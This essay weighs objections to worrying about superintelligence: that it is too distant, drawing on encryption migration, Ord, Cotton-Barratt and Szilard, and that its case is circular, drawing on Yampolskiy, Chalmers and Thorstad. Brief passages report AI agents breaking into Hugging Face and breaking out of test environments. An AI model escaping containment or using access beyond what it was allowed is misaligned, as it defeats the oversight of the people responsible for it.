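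Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was unfair. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI research instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no consideration of what anyone would breathe there.

Ng still thinks the fear of extinction is silly. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he called the claim "a ridiculous statement for any business to make", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He said that companies make such statements to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free rival models. But he also said that important engineering work remained to "corral" AI systems. In his view, that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had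 exposed engineering problems that people could solve. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them very safe by finding and fixing one fault after another, and said that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

In 2015 Ng didn't know how anyone could usefully work on controlling AI, but now he says engineers are doing it. He has in effect withdrawn the part of his Mars comparison that made it a good argument. His new comparison, with aviation, also has a weakness. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one killed only a tiny fraction of humanity, so others could study the wreckage. The same method will work for AI if small failures come first and teach engineers enough to prevent large ones.

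### How long preparation takes

Cryptographers have an exact version of Russell's rule. Quantum computers, if anyone builds large enough ones, will break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace this encryption before such machines exist, and sooner still if their secrets have to last. Let *x* be the number of years for which a secret needs protection, *y* the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Mosca's rule is to act now if

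*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 25 years, needs 10 years to switch to new encryption, and expects the first code-breaking quantum computer in 30 years. Although the threat is decades away, the hospital is already late, because 25 + 10 is more than 30. Even if it starts switching today, it will still be sending records under the old encryption in nine years. Those records should stay private until year 34, but a thief who copied them can read them in year 30.

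Superintelligence does not threaten old secrets in this way, so *x* is mostly irrelevant. The comparison is then between *y*, the time needed to learn how to control a superintelligence and to get developers to use the method, and *z*, the time until one arrives. Nobody knows either number, and comparing the best guesses can lead to serious mistakes.

For example, suppose that preparation will take 10, 20 or 40 years, that superintelligence is 15, 30 or 60 years away, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. On average, preparation takes about 23 years and superintelligence is 35 years away, which leaves nearly 12 years to spare. But even if preparation starts today, it will finish too late in three of the nine combinations. If it starts in 11 years, it will finish too late in five. Later researchers might work faster because they have better tools, but even if the delay halved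 the preparation time, they would be too late in four combinations, one more than if work started today.

These numbers are invented, and a sceptic can substitute others, such as 300 years until superintelligence and at most 50 years for any plausible preparation. Waiting would then be safe only if the sceptic were nearly certain about the 300 years, and forecasters' track record does not justify such certainty.

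### What happened with encryption

People began work on replacing public-key encryption while the threat to it from quantum computers still looked distant. The American standards agency NIST invited designs for "post-quantum" encryption in 2016, when quantum computers could do almost nothing useful, and published its first finished standards in 2024. Installing them takes even longer. In 2025 *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, from Britain's national cyber security agency, the NCSC, set out a timetable for organisations in Britain to have a plan by 2028, make the most urgent changes by 2031 and finish by 2035.

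From 2016 to 2035 is 19 years, so a government with secrets that must last 25 years had an *x* + *y* of 44 years in 2016. Even an official who thought that code-breaking quantum computers were 40 years away should have started immediately.

The reason to hurry was different from the one planners had expected. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

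They could do this because the new standards already existed. An organisation can install a standard quickly, but it takes years of failed attacks to give people a reason to trust one. Some designs fail during those years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The attack affected no working system because HAWK was still only a candidate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because so many new schemes were still under consideration.

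The early start has not removed the danger. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had drafted an article advising people to take their time over one part of the switch, redesigning systems to handle larger digital signatures. He abandoned that advice when the date to plan for moved from 2035 to 2029. Any secret that must last beyond the three years left is already at risk, however fast its owner switches.

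This also involved some luck, since the new standards might have shared the weakness. Anthropic's models have since found a theoretical attack on two of them, though it would need a quantum computer far beyond any realistic one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The experts quoted there advise organisations to build systems in which they can easily replace one algorithm with another. Such preparation is useful when nobody is sure what the threat will be.

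Quantum codebreaking is easier to prepare for than superintelligence, partly because mathematicians knew by 1994 exactly how a quantum computer would break the old codes. They could therefore design new codes to resist it decades before the machine existed. Nobody has a similar description of a superintelligence. The encryption case shows that a distant threat can't always wait, but it doesn't fully answer Ng's complaint that researchers had nothing definite to work on.

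### Early work on the wrong machine

The best defence of waiting is that early researchers may prepare for the wrong thing. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who takes the danger from AI very seriously, calls this "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. This person may later find that the main danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades too early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

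This has already happened to some extent in AI safety. In 2008 a commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, Mitchell Porter, praised Yudkowsky for turning the problem of a friendly superintelligence into something close to exact mathematics. The idea was to give the first superintelligence a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) with the right relation to what humans want. But developers later built language models, whose goals, if they have any, come from training and aren't written down anywhere, so much of the early work doesn't apply to them directly.

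Other early work was more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two results was better. They were interested in safety, and most experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. The method also made chatbots much easier to sell, so it may have sped up the development of the systems its inventors worried about.

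Ord argues that some work is worth doing before the threat is close. Finding out which problems matter, training people and persuading others to join are all more useful if done early. An hour spent early on building up a field might produce a hundred hours of work later. If the danger changes, people can still use their money, skill or influence against the new one. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last point, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

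Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). By then his median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't work, because it will probably last until shortly before such AI arrives, when only the crudest responses are left. He also warns against planning only for an early arrival. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so the book is four times as likely to be in time as to be too late.

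### Will later researchers do it better?

Later researchers will know more than today's, and there will probably be more of them. That seems to be a reason to leave the work to them, but Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that it is also partly a reason to start early. Many people will have time to work on superintelligence if it comes late, but only those working now can help if it comes early.

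Cotton-Barratt's model divides the future into two cases. Human-level AI comes "soon" if it arrives within 20 years and "later" if it takes 20 to 70. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of work then adds ten times as much to a total of 100 years as to a total of 1,000. The value of extra work on the soon case, divided by the value of extra work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

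- how likely AI is to come soon rather than later
- how well today's work fits the soon case compared with the later one
- how much work the later case will receive in total compared with the soon one.

He collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3. So although they thought AI was much less likely to come soon, extra work on that case was, by their guesses, about three times as valuable.

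A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each case has already received. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later case is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

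The guesses behind these results varied widely. In the first model, the lowest guess for each ratio gives a result of 0.12 and the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also left out the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years, because current work probably matters less in that case. But someone who believes the distance argument expects AI to take that long. The model can help a person who already wants to work on AI safety decide what to work on, but it can't show a convinced sceptic that the subject deserves any effort.

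Distance does explain why early work is unpopular. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will come soon. In the other 99% of cases, people who prepared for it will look as though they wasted twenty years, and later critics will say that the chance was obviously zero. People hate looking silly, so Cotton-Barratt expects too few to prepare, even when preparing is the right decision.

### What Szilard's head start achieved

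Leo Szilard is the standard example of someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted early. Katja Grace investigated his case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI and had an obvious interest in finding that acting early worked. The conclusions in MIRI's *New report* (2015) are mixed.

Szilard's predictions were excellent. Besides the chain reaction, he foresaw bombs thousands of times more powerful than any that then existed, and he realised that they could matter in the war with Germany. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. It isn't clear whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

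By 1939 Szilard was urging other physicists not to publish. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking every precaution.

Several physicists held back sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, its publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. American physicists later kept some results secret again, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a measurement of their own, gave up on graphite. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference,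 because the project was far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not seem to be why the American programme later accelerated.

Szilard's case counts against both sides, though one famous case can't settle how useful early work is. He knew what was coming years ahead and had something specific to do about it, so distance had not made the work pointless. But his earliest step, the patent, achieved nothing, and most of the steps that had an effect came in the last six years.

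### Leaving it to a few specialists

Aaronson's more modest reason for not worrying about the singularity was that other clever people were already worrying about it. He called this "comparative advantage", and saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids.

This is a sensible way for one person to choose a career. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's assumption, under which each extra researcher adds less as the total grows. But it relies on someone else being concerned, so it doesn't support the premise that superintelligence warrants no present concern.

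It also leaves open how many specialists are enough. A small group can look for asteroids because they know what an asteroid is and can count the ones they have found, but researchers on superintelligence can't measure how much of their job is left. Comparative advantage also changes with circumstances, because it depends on what each person would have to give up. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By then there were definite problems to solve, such as marking AI-written text so that a program can recognise it, and his own field had the right mathematics for them.

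### Do present harms lose out?

Ng has long made the stronger complaint that worry about superintelligence does harm now. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* that it was causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should be preparing for people to lose their jobs. In 2023 he acknowledged other risks, including bias, inaccurate answers and the concentration of power, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. In September 2026 he said that talk of extinction could distract from practical safety work, as Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reported.

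Aaronson made a broader version of this complaint. He suggested that before people upload their brains to computers, a reasonable first step might be to bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that had missed it. Porter answered that humanity needed to work on both at the same time, and that different people could do each.

The complaint is strongest where attention is limited. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on retraining call centre workers, and a researcher has only one career. But every problem competes for attention in this way, and that doesn't show which one deserves it. To show that resources are misdirected, a critic would have to compare what an extra hour or dollar achieves on each problem. In 2015 Ng called the long-term danger a phantom because he saw no realistic path to it from the methods of the day, most of which depended on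 large amounts of labelled data. Developers have since moved well beyond those methods.

Some work also serves both purposes. Stopping today's agents from breaking out of a test environment is the kind of practical problem Ng wants solved, and engineers would need to solve it before anyone could trust a more capable system. Other work serves mainly one purpose. Compensating people who have lost their jobs would do little to control a superintelligence, and proving theorems about idealised agents does not help the unemployed.

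Russell adds that people who ignore a technology's dangers can also lose its benefits. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the world added much less nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, net capacity grew each year by about a tenth as much as it had just before the accident.

### Small chances of vast harm

Some people argue that even if superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive soon, the stakes are too high to ignore. In its simplest form, this is the ordinary reasoning behind insurance. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average. Most people would want governments to spend something on preventing that.

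The reasoning becomes suspect when it relies entirely on the size of the harm. Philosophers illustrate this with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon threatens to torture a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You think the chance that the threat is real is absurdly small. But the stranger can always name a larger number of victims, and if you multiply the chance by the harm, you will eventually have to pay. The mistake is to accept a probability without evidence because the harm is so large. At such tiny probabilities, you also can't tell whether paying is more likely to prevent the torture or to cause it.

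Arguments about human extinction can go wrong in a similar way if they count everyone who might live in the next million years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such calculations often ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* adds that, surprisingly, preventing one catastrophe may be worth less when the world is more dangerous.

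If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the danger from the present century raises the average to five. If the danger is only 1% per century, removing it from the present century raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain in both cases is one century, which is large but not astronomical. It becomes astronomical only if the danger is high now and will be very low afterwards. If the present risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.01%, removing the present risk gains about 2,000 centuries. Some people expect a well-controlled superintelligence to make the future that safe, but this needs a separate argument.

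The case for concern about AI doesn't have to rely on future generations or tiny chances. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate may be far too high, but people can argue about it with evidence, and even a hundredth of that risk would matter to people alive today.

The more doubtful number is how much any particular work would reduce the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. A billion-dollar research programme that removed a hundredth of this danger would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than most medicine. If it removed only a millionth, it would save 80 lives at $12.5 million each, and the money would do more good in a hospital. The two calculations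 differ only in how productive the work is, which was Ng's original question and has to be answered separately for each proposal.

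## The charge of circular reasoning: a final AI that does all the remaining work

The charge of circularity concerns the reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence at all, not when they expect it. Critics have faulted those reasons in four ways. Some argue that an AI could build a superintelligence only if it already had whatever human researchers lack. Some accuse believers of deriving their conclusion from a definition, and others accuse them of restating it as evidence. The most common accusation is that believers leave every hard problem to a machine that does not exist yet.

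### Does the builder already need what is missing?

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, put the first objection bluntly. If an agent can produce a more intelligent agent, he wrote, "it would already be as capable as that new agent". Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. People cannot build a superintelligence now, because they lack some ability.
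2. Believers expect people to build a lesser AI, which will then build the superintelligence.
3. Whatever builds a superintelligence must already have the missing ability.
4. So the lesser AI would have to be a superintelligence already, and believers have not explained where it comes from.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, listed this among many possible obstacles, and thought it an open question whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one. He also sketched a proof by contradiction. If a program that can't solve a certain problem rewrote its own code and then solved the problem, the rewriting would be part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all.

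The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the engineers who built Deep Blue could not beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and they didn't need to in order to build a machine that beat him in 1997. In the wide sense, they could beat him, by building that machine. If "can" has the wide sense, premise 3 is true but harmless, because people may already be able to build a superintelligence by first building lesser machines.

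Yampolskiy also mentions an argument that no program can output another of greater algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce the same thing. But length is a poor measure of ability. A few pages of code could play perfect chess given unlimited time, while a program that prints a million random digits must be very long and can do nothing else. A learning program also takes in outside data, so it can end up with information that was not in its original code.

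Making the first flat metal plate posed a similar puzzle, because workshops test whether a plate is flat by comparing it with one known to be flat. In the nineteenth century, Joseph Whitworth promoted a method that produces flat plates without a flat one to start from. A worker takes three rough plates, compares them in pairs and scrapes away the high spots where they touch. Two plates alone might end up as a dome and a matching hollow. But three plates can all fit one another only if they are all flat, because two plates that both fit a dome are both hollow and don't fit each other.

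Compilers are a closer comparison. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a new compiler in the same language it translates, and use an older, cruder compiler to translate it. The new compiler then produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one translated it. So the programmers have it translate its own source code, and they get a compiler that runs fast and produces fast programs.

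An optimising program can improve itself, but it gains little or nothing by repeating the process. Yampolskiy imagines one that speeds itself up by perhaps 20% the first time and 3% the second, about 24% in total, and soon not at all. So a tool can make a better tool without any circularity, but the process may stop almost at once unless somebody supplies a new idea.

Some AI researchers call the belief that an AI could keep improving itself without stalling the "bootstrap fallacy", after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, explains that the label comes from decades of experience with learning programs that improved for a while and then stopped. The best known were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The objection is therefore a generalisation from the programs people had tried rather than the discovery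 of a logical error, and a different program could refute it.

Hall acknowledged that no chimpanzee will ever build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and that individual people do not improve their own intelligence without limit. But he found the scientific community a convincing counterexample. Every scientist has limited memory and eventually dies, while science as a whole has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn and keeps replacing the ideas that held it back. Hall concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like the scientific community. This answers the charge that improvement must stop at the level of the improver, but it doesn't show how fast such a machine would improve, and it assumes that human-level AI can be built.

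The objection also exaggerates how many abilities the builder needs. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical defence of I. J. Good's idea, Chalmers (2010) noted that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems. He gave programming as an example of an ability that might amplify itself. Today's AI is uneven in this way. It writes most of the new code at Anthropic, yet the best model still fails on more than half of a set of freelance projects.

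Another difficulty is that a machine could keep getting better at programming without getting better at anything else people care about. Chalmers called this a "correlation obstacle". He thought that as machines got better at designing AI, they were more likely to get better at science than at being happy.

In another version of the objection, the engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody can design a mind greater than the human mind without a complete psychology of the human mind. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite different from that of human intelligence. Developers did take such a route to language models. Yampolskiy adds that a system can't fully simulate itself, since the simulation would use up all its memory and leave no room to record the result. But AI researchers rarely need to predict in full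 what a new design will do, because they train a small version and test it.

Testing also has limits, because it is hard to evaluate an AI that is cleverer than the tester. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can check an answer that it could never have found. But in other work, an AI might be unable to tell whether its successor was an improvement.

Premise 3 is therefore false in the sense that the objection needs, and the bootstrapping story is a causal loop rather than a circular argument. The remaining question is where the loop gets going. John von Neumann thought that machines that build machines would produce ever poorer ones below a critical size, and that above it the process could become explosive. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the same question for today's systems and proposes that self-improvement will compound only in a system with the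 right kind of self-reference.

### A machine that can do anything, by definition

The computer scientist Toby Walsh has objected that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered that a superintelligence outperforms people in all domains, "as required by definition of superintelligence", and so in AI research too. It would therefore improve its successors up to any physical or mathematical limit.

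A critic can break this answer into three steps. First, a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything. Second, it is therefore better than people at AI research. Third, it will therefore make every possible improvement. The second step is fine, and Good made it in 1965 when he observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The third does not follow. A chess program that outplays every human still can't win from a lost position. If the best human researchers could improve some design by 5% before running out of ideas, a machine that improved it by 6% would be better than they are, but might then run out of ideas too.

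Yampolskiy acknowledged the gap, writing that a superintelligence would improve intelligence if improvement is possible, but that this possibility "remains a speculation". He called this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six.

It is not circular to use a definition to say what something would do if it existed. If "panacea" means a medicine that cures every disease, then a panacea would cure malaria. But the definition gives no reason to think that a chemist will ever make one, and a health ministry that cancelled its order of mosquito nets because panaceas cure malaria would be making a serious mistake. Good's argument about what an ultraintelligent machine would do is conditional in the same way, so his expectation that somebody would build one in the twentieth century needed other support.

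If a believer uses the definition to dismiss every counterexample, the claim predicts nothing. Suppose a biologist doubts that a superintelligence could end ageing within a year, and the believer replies that a machine that failed would not be a real superintelligence. No result could then prove the claim wrong. Yampolskiy does not argue this way. Walsh had noted that some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly. Yampolskiy agreed, and said that nobody requires a superintelligence to solve them.

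The choice of scale for intelligence can also decide in advance whether the argument succeeds. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test. The gains keep growing on that scale, but on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, each machine is one step above the last. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore asked for a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. That requirement is reasonable but leaves room for dispute.

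A recent exchange shows how easily people can settle a factual question by definition. In *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a co-author defended the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. A reader objected that running five copies of ChatGPT does not make the final ideas five times as good. The co-author asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies would start with the same ideas, the co-author argued, but people can retrain and think of new things, so the copies would soon be worth about as much as newly hired engineers, or more.

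The reader suspected a hidden assumption that AI will at some point stop behaving like a language model and start behaving like a "little guy in the computer". The co-author's confidence did depend on assuming that any human-level digital researcher would be mentally flexible. That assumption is legitimate in a claim about what such a researcher could do. We can infer little from that claim about an AI that proves theorems brilliantly but lacks Ava's ability to retrain, and companies may well put thousands of copies of that AI to work first.

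### Chalmers's attempt to argue without a circle

Chalmers wanted an argument that any opponent could reject only by rejecting a particular premise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. Somebody will build AI within centuries.
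2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line, which roughly means that nothing gets in the way. He said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it would more likely than not arrive by 2100.

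Chalmers defined "defeater" narrowly so that the phrase "absent defeaters" would not make his argument circular. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be that there will be a singularity unless there isn't. In his definition, a defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on AI research, or a machine's decision not to build a successor. If no machine were able to design a better one, the argument would be wrong, because a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater. The boundary is not always clear, and Chalmers admitted that a shortage of resources might fall on either side of it.

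He supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to copy in enough detail, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Neither reason involves a later, cleverer AI, so neither depends on the conclusion.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers who reach human level by training a program can go on to improve the training.

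An extendible method will, by definition, take AI beyond the human level. That alone would prove little, but Chalmers treats whether the first AI will come from such a method as a separate, factual question. The record since 2010 supports him so far, as developers have repeatedly improved language models by enlarging them and refining their training. An opponent can still hold that the method will stop producing improvements near the human level, but would then have to explain why it should stop there.

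Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supposes that each machine designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 10%, then 49 generations produce a machine with a hundred times the intelligence of the first, assuming intelligence can be meaningfully measured on such a scale. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and continue to halve, the total gain is only about 21%, however many generations there are.

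The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the gains not shrinking. Chalmers calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. It only has to hold for some type of machine, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

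The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum gain at each step. This answers the objection to the argument's logic, but it doesn't show that the gains would occur, so McDermott's doubt now applies to the proportionality thesis instead.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed how much the thesis matters by applying Good's reasoning to schools. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who was better at teaching than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, so the form of Good's argument can't by itself make an intelligence explosion plausible. Chalmers suggested that the analogy fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching,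 and because the pupils' brains have a fixed capacity. An AI designer can change the brain as well as the lessons, but that removes only one reason to expect the gains to shrink.

Chalmers's argument is valid, and it is not circular, because each premise has support independent of the conclusion. But it is only as strong as the proportionality thesis. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on that thesis.

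### Evidence that repeats the conclusion

According to David Thorstad, Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis against the threat of shrinking gains in just two sentences. In the first, Chalmers writes that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", and so to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation. Thorstad calls this "a restatement of the proportionality thesis". If he is right, the argument is circular, because it supports the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in design ability with the claim that it brings a more than proportionate increase in the intelligence of what is designed.

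"Unsupported" is a fairer description of Chalmers's sentence than "circular", though it is no more comforting for anyone who relies on the thesis. The sentence makes a stronger claim than the thesis and adds a mechanism, the breakthroughs, without any evidence for them. Similarly, a shopkeeper might predict that her sales will double next year because many more customers will come in. She has added something new by describing how sales might double, but she has given no reason to expect the customers.

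The evidence has to come from the other sentence, in which Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. And the thesis is about designers who produce better designers, but Turing's machines couldn't design anything.

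These are good objections. They are also objections to weak evidence, and weak evidence is a different fault from circular reasoning.

Thorstad makes the same accusation against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that at some stage a given amount of design effort may bring large gains in intelligence. Thorstad accepts Bostrom's points that engineers could quickly improve the first working copy of a brain, train an AI on far more text, or give it better hardware, but he doubts that these advances would add up to an explosion. He thinks that another of Bostrom's arguments misreads the history of computer chips.

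Thorstad describes the remaining two scenarios as "thinly veiled assertions of the core hope" behind the singularity hypothesis. In one, humanity is a single insight away from superintelligence, so a lone programmer in a basement might set off the intelligence explosion. In the other, an AI becomes good enough at general reasoning to use that ability to improve itself rapidly. He grants that both are possible, but asks for evidence that either is likely.

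Whether the charge is fair depends on what the scenarios are for. Describing one way an intelligence explosion could happen is a useful reply to someone who says it could not. But Bostrom also argues that a takeoff lasting from minutes to a few years is very likely, and a story about what is possible can't support that claim. Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less probable, since more has to happen as described.

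The second scenario has become easier to test since 2014. General-purpose models now do part of the research that produces their successors, so the scenario has at least begun. People can measure whether improvement then becomes rapid, and the measurements would provide evidence that the story alone did not.

Chalmers had faced a harsher complaint about a talk on the same argument. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote that Chalmers had given no reasons for any of his premises and had left it to others to disprove them. Pigliucci called this "the oldest trick in the rhetorical toolbox". The published paper argues for each premise at some length, so the complaint does not apply to it, except partly in the case of the proportionality thesis. There, Chalmers says that opponents need to make clear where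 the argument fails, but also that proponents need to show that there will be no obstacles.

Thorstad's critics have mostly replied by defending weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improving AI systems could still change enough in a short time to matter for safety. Davidson and his co-author likewise distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying. They also offer data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. This is the right kind of answer to the charge that the argument restates its conclusion, because the data and the model's assumptions can be wrong independently of that conclusion.

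Readers of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper offered other answers. One argued that humans must be close to the stupidest creatures that could design anything cleverer than themselves, since our talent for science is a by-product of simpler skills such as using tools. This argument is independent of the hypothesis, and it suggests that intelligence could go far beyond ours. But it does not show that each improvement would make the next one easier.

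The same reader asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an actual explosion. The question is fair, because a demand for evidence that nobody could supply before the event would be as empty as a definition that nothing could contradict. But if AI took over a growing share of research, and the same research effort kept producing equal or larger gains, the proportionality thesis would have the support that Chalmers could not give it in 2010.

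### Leaving the hard problems to the machine

Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that after the singularity "human aging and illness will be reversed; pollution will be stopped", and that hunger and poverty would be solved. In his debate with George Dvorsky, Ramez Naam mocked this kind of thinking: "Worried about your health? The Singularity will take care of it." Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, lists the belief that a superintelligence "can solve most of our problems" among five common assumptions for which he finds no evidence. He calls this belief "thinkism", the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

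People who run large organisations have said similar things. Demis Hassabis used to describe DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said at a conference in Washington that the world was going to miss its climate targets anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back and still have the problem.

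As the critic reconstructs it, the argument is that a certain problem is too hard for people, but a future AI will be able to solve it, so people can leave it to the AI. This is not circular as it stands. Similarly, a patient with a slow illness may sensibly put off a risky operation because a better treatment is in trials. Whether waiting is sensible depends on the evidence for the treatment, how soon it is likely to come, and what happens to the patient if it never does.

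By that test, Hassabis has some evidence. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. But the program depended on some 170,000 protein structures that people had determined in laboratories over decades. AlphaFold supports the claim that AI can solve some hard scientific problems when the data exist, which is a much smaller claim than that it can solve "everything else."

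Schmidt's bet is weaker. If there is a 60% chance that AI will supply a remedy for climate change in time, anyone who relaxes other efforts because of it accepts a 40% chance of higher emissions and no remedy. Much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries. Schmidt could answer that those other efforts were already failing, but that is a claim about politics, and the prospects of AI don't support it. He also doesn't have to choose between AI and other efforts, since a government can build power lines while a company trains models.

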